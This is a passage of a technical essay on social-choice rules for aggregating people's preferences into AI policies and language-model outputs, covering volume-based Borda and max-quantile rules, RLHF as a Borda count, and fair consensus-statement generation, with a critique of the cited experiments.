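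The paper suggests breaking such ties by choosing the tied policy with the highest sum of returns. This makes the winner Pareto optimal, but the result again depends on the scale of each person's rewards. With the original rewards, the tie-break picks an even mixture of c with either a or b, but if Ann's rewards double, it picks "always a". The tie-break is therefore invariant to scale only if everyone's returns are first normalised to run from 0 to 1. The veto core and max-quantile algorithms use the same tie-break, though it matters less when few policies remain.

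### The Borda count

A policy's Borda score is the sum of everyone's volume ranks for it. "Always c" scores 1.2 and "always a" scores 1. Mixing c with either favourite lowers the score, so "always c" wins.

Unlike the ordinary Borda count over the three actions, this version accounts for how much Ann and Ben like the compromise, c. If both valued c at only 0.1, its score would be 0.2, and a coin toss between a and b would win with 1.44.

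The max-quantile policy gets at least 1/e of the best possible Borda score. A q-quantile fair policy gives each of the n people a volume rank of at least q, so its Borda score is at least qn. No policy can score more than n, so a q-quantile fair policy gets at least a fraction q of the best possible score. By Grünbaum's inequality, q is at least 1/e for the max-quantile policy.

Alamdari and colleagues leave open whether there is a fast way to find the Borda winner itself, but they suspect that the problem is NP-hard. The volume rank is an S-shaped function of return, and maximising sums of S-shaped functions is NP-hard in general. But the upper part of each curve is concave, so it gets flatter as returns rise. If the winner is on the upper part of everyone's curve, standard convex optimisation can find it. Ann's and Ben's curves both start to flatten at a return of 0.6, and c is the only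 policy that gives both of them that much.

For other cases, another integer program divides each person's returns into small steps and looks up the volume rank at each step. The policy it finds scores at least as high as the best score possible when returns are rounded down. Its score may still be far from the true maximum, because a small change in return can change the volume rank a lot where the curve is steep.

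### Exaggerating one's preferences

People can sometimes gain by misreporting their rewards. If Ann says that *c* is worth only 0.5 to her, the max-quantile rule compensates her by choosing *a* about 5% of the time, and her true return rises from 0.6 to about 0.62. But if she says that *c* is worth nothing, the rule drops *c* and chooses *a* 39% of the time and *b* 61%, and her true return falls to 0.39.

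The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that ordinary voting rules can't avoid such incentives unless they are unreasonable in some other way, such as having a dictator. Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that the same is true for policies. They argue that cheating would be difficult if a program learned the rewards from behaviour, since Ann would have to act out the false preferences convincingly. Cheating would be easier if people simply stated their preferences.

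### The warehouse experiment

The rules were tested on the inspection problem with five warehouses, 243 states and six actions. An uninspected warehouse tends to go from normal to risky, and then to have an incident. Each inspection costs 1, and each person suffers a penalty for incidents at the warehouses they care about. The basic penalties range from 100 to 250 and are multiplied by a personal factor between 0.25 and the number of people. With ten people, one person's penalty can therefore be 40 times as large as another's for the same incident.

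The experiments used two scenarios, with ten random instances of each. In one, five people each care about a different warehouse. In the other, ten people each care about a random subset of the warehouses. The volume ranks were estimated by sampling 500,000 random policies per instance and fitting a smooth S-shaped curve to each person's returns. Sampling took up to two hours per instance, and each rule then ran in under ten minutes.

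They normalised the resulting returns to run from 0 to 1 and compared them using the Gini index and Nash welfare. The Gini index is 0 when everyone has the same return and rises with inequality. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, which is higher when people do well and nobody does very badly.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash welfare, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash welfare, 10 people |
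|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| 0.8-approval | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| 0.9-approval | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

All four volume-based rules did better than the utilitarian and egalitarian rules on both measures. Max-quantile gave the most equal results. With ten people, Borda had slightly higher Nash welfare than max-quantile, but the difference (0.033) is only a little larger than each rule's standard error (about 0.025). Plurality, which is not in the table, produced policies that reflected almost no one's preferences.

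The Borda result may slightly overstate how well the rule performs. The paper didn't use its integer program for Borda. Instead, it checked that some policy put everyone on the upper part of each person's curve, then optimised using the concave part. If the search stayed within that region, it gave each person a minimum return that the Borda rule itself doesn't guarantee.

A bigger problem is that the utilitarian and egalitarian rules used the raw rewards, with their arbitrary personal factors, while the measures of success used normalised returns. The egalitarian rule was therefore equalising a different quantity from the one measured, which explains how it could come out as more unequal than the utilitarian rule with ten people. The experiment confirms that arbitrary scales can do a lot of harm, but it doesn't show that measuring volumes is the best remedy.

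That would require comparing the volume-based rules with simpler rules that also ignore scale, such as relative utilitarianism or the egalitarian rule with normalised returns. Another option for the comparison is to maximise the Nash welfare of the normalised returns directly. By definition, no other rule could beat this on Nash welfare in any instance, and it needs only convex optimisation and no sampling.

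It is also unclear how well the samples represent volumes. Estimating volume ranks requires policies drawn uniformly from the occupancy polytope, but the paper describes the policies only as "random". An obvious way to draw a random policy, choosing the action probabilities separately in each state, generally gives a different distribution. For example, the single warehouse from earlier might stay at risk until someone inspects it. If the probability of inspection in each state is uniformly random, the warehouse is then at risk 37% of the time on average, compared with 44% for policies drawn uniformly from the polytope.

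When there are many states, even uniform samples may include no policies close to the best one. Suppose the system visits 243 states equally often whatever it does, and a person likes one of the six actions in each state. The best policy gives that person a return of 1, and a uniformly random one gives about 0.17. Because the return averages over so many states, even the best of 500,000 samples would typically reach only about 0.21. The volume rank of any better policy would then depend on the shape of the fitted curve rather than on the samples. At an alpha of 0.9, the person would also approve of any policy with a return above about 0.18, so a policy could be in their top 10% and still be barely better than random. These problems are probably less severe in the warehouse problem, where the system visits some states much more often than others.

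## Pluralistic alignment: from volumes of policies to language models

Alamdari and colleagues describe policy aggregation as closely related to pluralistic alignment, where much of the recent work is about language models. A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word). But Alamdari and colleagues say that their methods need further algorithmic advances to go beyond thousands of people, states and actions, and the number of possible texts passes that limit within a sentence. With only three choices for each token, there are about 3.5 billion possible texts of 20 tokens.

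Applying these voting rules to text therefore requires deciding which texts count as alternatives and how much weight to give each one. Measuring volumes of policies involves the same decision, though it is easy to miss.

### Two copies of the same action

Suppose Ben's favourite action, b, is to inspect a warehouse, and there are two equally good inspectors. One engineer might list this as a single action and another as two. Ann values both versions at 0 and Ben values both at 1, so the way the action is listed doesn't affect anything they care about. But listing it as two turns the triangle of policies into a tetrahedron, and a random policy then chooses an inspection half the time on average instead of a third.

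This changes the volume ranks of "always c". The policies that Ben likes no better than c form a smaller tetrahedron with a corner at a. It covers 60% of the edge from a to each version of b and the whole edge from a to c, so it contains 0.6 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.36 of the full tetrahedron's volume. By a similar calculation, Ann's volume rank for c rises to 0.84.

| | One b | Two copies | Three copies |
|---|---|---|---|
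| Ann's volume rank for c | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Ben's volume rank for c | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Max-quantile policy | always c | 73% c, 27% b | 56% c, 44% b |
| Borda winner | always c | always c | 78% c, 22% b |
| Highest normalised sum | always c | always c | always c |

With two copies of the action, Ben alone can veto c, because each of two people may veto half of the volume. The max-quantile rule moves towards b. Borda still picks c, but with a third copy it also moves away from c. Relative utilitarianism, which adds up normalised returns, is unaffected because copying an action doesn't change anyone's return.

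Volume ranks were meant to keep the arbitrary scale of the rewards from affecting the outcome, but the number of copies of an action can be just as arbitrary. An engineer could merge identical actions before measuring anything, but this doesn't help if the copies differ slightly, for example because Ben finds one inspector a little friendlier.

### Choosing what to measure against

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) study this problem for statements instead of policies. They look for a statement that a divided population can accept, among the unlimited number a language model could write. They use the proportional veto core, but measure a set of statements by its probability under a distribution D instead of by volume. The critical ε of a statement is the smallest safety margin ε at which no group can block it, so a lower value means better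 common ground.

The distribution measures how much influence each group deserves, and Chooi and colleagues accept that the number of similar statements matters. They criticize the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes group statements from people's opinions and chooses among them by the Schulze voting rule. Under that rule, adding exact copies of an option doesn't help or hurt it. Suppose a model writes 99 interchangeable neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins under Schulze, however rare it is. In the veto core, the minority can block it because nearly all the other statements are better for them. Chooi and colleagues also point out that immunity to exact copies doesn't guarantee immunity to statements that are merely similar.

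This is a good reason to let frequency matter when the frequencies are meaningful, but it doesn't justify counting inspectors. An engineer could fix the share of b at one third however many inspectors there are, but someone would have to choose that share, and Chooi and colleagues say the distribution should be broadly acceptable to the voters.

They suggest using a model that is fairly neutral politically, or picking a random voter and having a model write a statement from that person's perspective. For Ann and Ben, the second option would produce a and b half the time each. None of the three actions could then be blocked, so the core would no longer favour the compromise. They also consider weighting each alternative by people's total utility for it, after making each person's utilities add up to 1. But this brings back the problem of scale, since adding a constant to someone's rewards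 changes the weights.

### Finding common ground by sampling

The algorithm draws statements from D, picks a random voter, and removes that voter's least favourite statement. It repeats the removal with new random voters until one statement remains.

The survivor is in the veto core of the sample, for the same reason as when people take turns to remove policies. Chooi and colleagues prove that with enough samples, the survivor is very likely to be in the core for the whole population too. The number of samples needed is of order 1/ε², up to a logarithmic factor, and doesn't depend on the number of voters.

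For ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives about 10,800 statements and nearly as many questions to voters. In the early questions, a voter must pick the worst of thousands of statements. Voters could compare two statements at a time instead, but that would take about 58 million comparisons in total. Because the formula is a worst-case guarantee, far smaller samples may do well in practice.

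No algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Suppose there are two statements, each preferred by half of the voters, and the model writes one of them slightly more than half the time. The core can then contain only the more frequent statement, and identifying it takes about 1/ε² samples, as with a slightly biased coin. The example also shows that the model's distribution can determine the outcome, since the voters are evenly split and the statement the model writes more often wins.

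Chooi and colleagues tested voting rules on six political topics. For each topic, they gave a language model 100 personas and had it write a statement for each one, then rank all 100 statements from each persona's point of view. They gave the rules only 20 voters and 20 statements at a time. The veto rule they tested was an existing one, veto by consumption, which also finds a statement in the core of the sample. The table gives the average critical ε for some of the methods.

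| Method | Abortion | Healthcare | Abortion, conservative voters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0013 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0005 | – |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030 | – |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0158 | – |
| Language model, given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.0080 | 0.2775 |
| Language model, given statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.0038 | 0.1980 |
| Language model, given voters' personas | 0.0030 | 0.0040 | 0.1065 |
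| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0082 | 0.1751 |

Among the voting rules, Borda came second to veto on every topic, and plurality did worse than picking a statement at random. A language model that wrote its own compromise did well for the mixed population. When all the voters were conservative, it did much worse on abortion, even when it was given their rankings.

The veto rule's win is unsurprising, since critical ε measures what that rule is designed to achieve. The result for conservative voters is more informative, because it suggests that a model can be wrong about what counts as common ground for a particular group. But a model simulated all these voters, so the experiment doesn't show how real conservatives would rank the statements.

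### The Borda count in reward learning

Many language models are already trained with something like a Borda count. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare pairs of responses, and a program fits a reward r(y) to each response y. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, an annotator prefers y to y′ with probability σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is an S-shaped function rising from 0 to 1. The program then trains the language model to produce responses with high rewards.

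Halpern and colleagues explain what happens when the annotators disagree. In the ideal case, the program has unlimited comparisons and can give every response any reward it likes. The best fit then satisfies, for every response y,

average over y′ of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = average over y′ of P(y ≻ y′),

where P(y ≻ y′) is the probability that a random annotator prefers y to y′. The right-hand side is the Borda score of y, its win rate against a random rival. The left-hand side increases with r(y), so the responses with higher Borda scores are exactly the ones with higher rewards.

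Borda over policies is also a win rate, but it compares each policy with alternatives drawn uniformly from the occupancy polytope. In reward learning, the alternatives come from whatever process produced the training data, and annotators compare single responses, never mixtures. If Ann and Ben always chose the action with the higher reward, every pair of actions would get one vote each way, and the result would be the same three-way tie as in an ordinary Borda count.

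The tie breaks if people choose inconsistently. If Ann and Ben follow the Boltzmann model with β = 5, Ann prefers a to c 88% of the time, but Ben prefers c to a 95% of the time. On average c beats a by about 54% to 46%, and by symmetry it beats b by the same margin. We can therefore learn something about how strongly people feel from the noise in their answers.

The choice of rivals can also change the winner. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. One type values responses A, B and C at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. If C makes up 2% of the rivals, B has a higher Borda score than A. If it makes up 4%, A has the higher score. Collecting more comparisons with the same mix of rivals doesn't fix this.

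Shirali and colleagues checked how common this is using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, with rewards estimated from the answers of different political groups. Changing the mix of rivals could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. In half of those 306 cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking.

Real training departs from the ideal case in other ways. If developers first replace each set of conflicting judgements with the majority's choice, the result is closer to the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a response beats by majority vote. A real reward model also has to use the same parameters for all responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can make a simple linear reward model rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the lower-ranked one.

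### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer in many slightly different ways. Each version adds another alternative to the comparisons, so the learned rewards can depend on how many paraphrases of each answer the data contains. This is the same problem as with the two inspectors, but it is harder to fix because the paraphrases are rarely identical.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that represents responses as points in a fixed space, where similar ones are close together. It weights each response by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. Two paraphrases then split roughly the weight that one of them would have had alone. If people's preferences vary smoothly across the space, adding a near-duplicate hardly changes the rewards.

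This remedy also measures volumes, but it avoids the problem that volumes cause for policies. Adding a second inspector adds a dimension to the occupancy polytope and changes the share of policies that use b, whereas adding a paraphrase only divides a region of an existing space. However, someone has to decide what counts as close. A space that puts "inspect the warehouse" near "don't inspect the warehouse" because the words are similar would give bad weights.

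### How much welfare Borda can lose

Researchers who judge a rule by people's average reward measure its distortion, which is the best achievable average divided by the average under the chosen policy, in the worst case consistent with the comparisons. Halpern and colleagues report bounds for rewards between 0 and 1, where a parameter η measures how reliably annotators choose the response they value more. When η is large, Borda's worst-case distortion is at least about η and at most of order η². More reliable annotators make this distortion worse because their choices give less information about how strongly they feel.

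A maximal lottery does better. It is a random choice among responses that does at least as well as any other random choice when people compare a draw from each. If one response beats every other by majority vote, the lottery always picks it. If no response does, because majority preferences form a cycle, it randomizes over several. Its distortion is at most about η/2, and no rule that uses one anonymous comparison per annotator can improve on this in the worst case. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery by comparing its responses with those of other versions of itself. Adding near-copies of a response can change a maximal lottery, however similar they are, though adding exact copies does not.

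These results assume that average reward is the right goal. Shirali and colleagues argue that it is, at least when one policy has to serve everyone. Under their choice model, knowing how often each type of user prefers one response to another determines that type's rewards except for an added constant. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum combines rewards so that these constants never affect the ranking. This rules out the egalitarian rule and Nash welfare. They weight people equally because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

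This seems to contradict Alamdari and colleagues, who reject adding up rewards because each person's reward scale is arbitrary. But Shirali and colleagues assume a common unit by using the same choice model for everyone, just as using one β for both Ann and Ben does. If Ann's preferences are no stronger than Ben's but she answers more carefully, the shared model makes her rewards look larger and gives her more influence. The argument for average reward therefore depends on people being equally reliable.

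If the assumption holds, ignoring scale can lead to a choice with a lower average reward. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second swaps the values for long and short, and the third values a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The average reward is 1.33 for long or short summaries and 1 for medium ones, but Borda ranks medium first. Borda over policies would choose medium 57% of the time and each of the others about 21%. It gives the third type's mild preference as much weight as the strong preferences of the other two.

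Shirali and colleagues prove, however, that anonymous comparisons are not enough to learn even the ranking that average reward produces. Knowing which pairs of answers came from the same person helps, and knowing each annotator's type helps more. In a test with three simulated types of user, a method that used this information agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of comparisons, compared with 89.6% for standard reward learning. Shirali and colleagues also say that the choice of aggregation is ultimately a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

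### Writing a statement one token at a time

The work on text generation closest to policy aggregation is *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2026). It models writing a statement as a decision process with one reward function per person. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token. A person's rewards are based on how likely a language model is to choose each token when given that person's written opinion.

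In the example, one person wants solar power and another wants nuclear. A statement about investing in "a diverse portfolio" of clean energy has a probability of 0.56 under the first person's model and 0.63 under the second's. A version that prioritises solar has probabilities of 0.49 and 0.14, and "go nuclear" has 0.20 and 0.60. The egalitarian rule picks the statement whose lower probability is highest, which is the diverse portfolio.

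If a random choice among statements is acceptable, Blair and Larson maximise the Nash welfare of people's expected utilities instead of using volumes. This guarantees that no group can do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to other statements. The method requires listing all the candidate statements, so for longer texts they group tokens into chunks and consider fewer candidates. The guarantee then covers only those candidates, and Blair and Larson prove that the loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large if the omitted candidates include statements that everyone likes.

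When they need a single statement, they use the egalitarian rule with beam search, which keeps only the few most promising partial texts at each step. They tested this on three issues from the Habermas Machine's data. They scored each statement by its perplexity for the worst-off person, which is lower when that person's model assigns the text a higher probability.

| Method | Average worst-case perplexity |
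|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Looking four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four samples | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine, using the same model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statements | 15.69 |

Beam search optimises the same score that the test uses, with the same model, so this doesn't show that people would prefer its statements. The original Habermas Machine's statements were written by a different model, which probably also raised their perplexity. In a separate test with 42 people's views on abortion, the likelihoods predicted people's ratings of statements, and predicted them better when the model saw more of each person's opinion. But the correlation was still "somewhat low" when the model saw the full opinions.

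The egalitarian rule also compares these likelihoods between people. Someone who writes in an unusual way might get low likelihoods for every statement and so have more influence on the result, even if they would be happy with most of the statements.

### Misreporting preferences

Alamdari and colleagues argue that cheating is difficult because false preferences are hard to act out. This argument doesn't help much with language models, where annotators only have to say which response they prefer.

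For example, suppose three annotators rank responses x, y, z and two rank them y, x, z. With honest answers, x gets 8 Borda points and y gets 7. If the two who prefer y falsely rank x below z, which everyone likes least, x drops to 6 points and y wins. Standard reward learning ranks responses by Borda score in the ideal case, so these two annotators could make their favourite win there in the same way.

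*Population-Proportional Preference Learning* (2025) aims to limit, rather than eliminate, what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. Under its axiom of bounded manipulability, the limit depends on the group's share of the population. A small group might still benefit from lying, but it couldn't take over the outcome.
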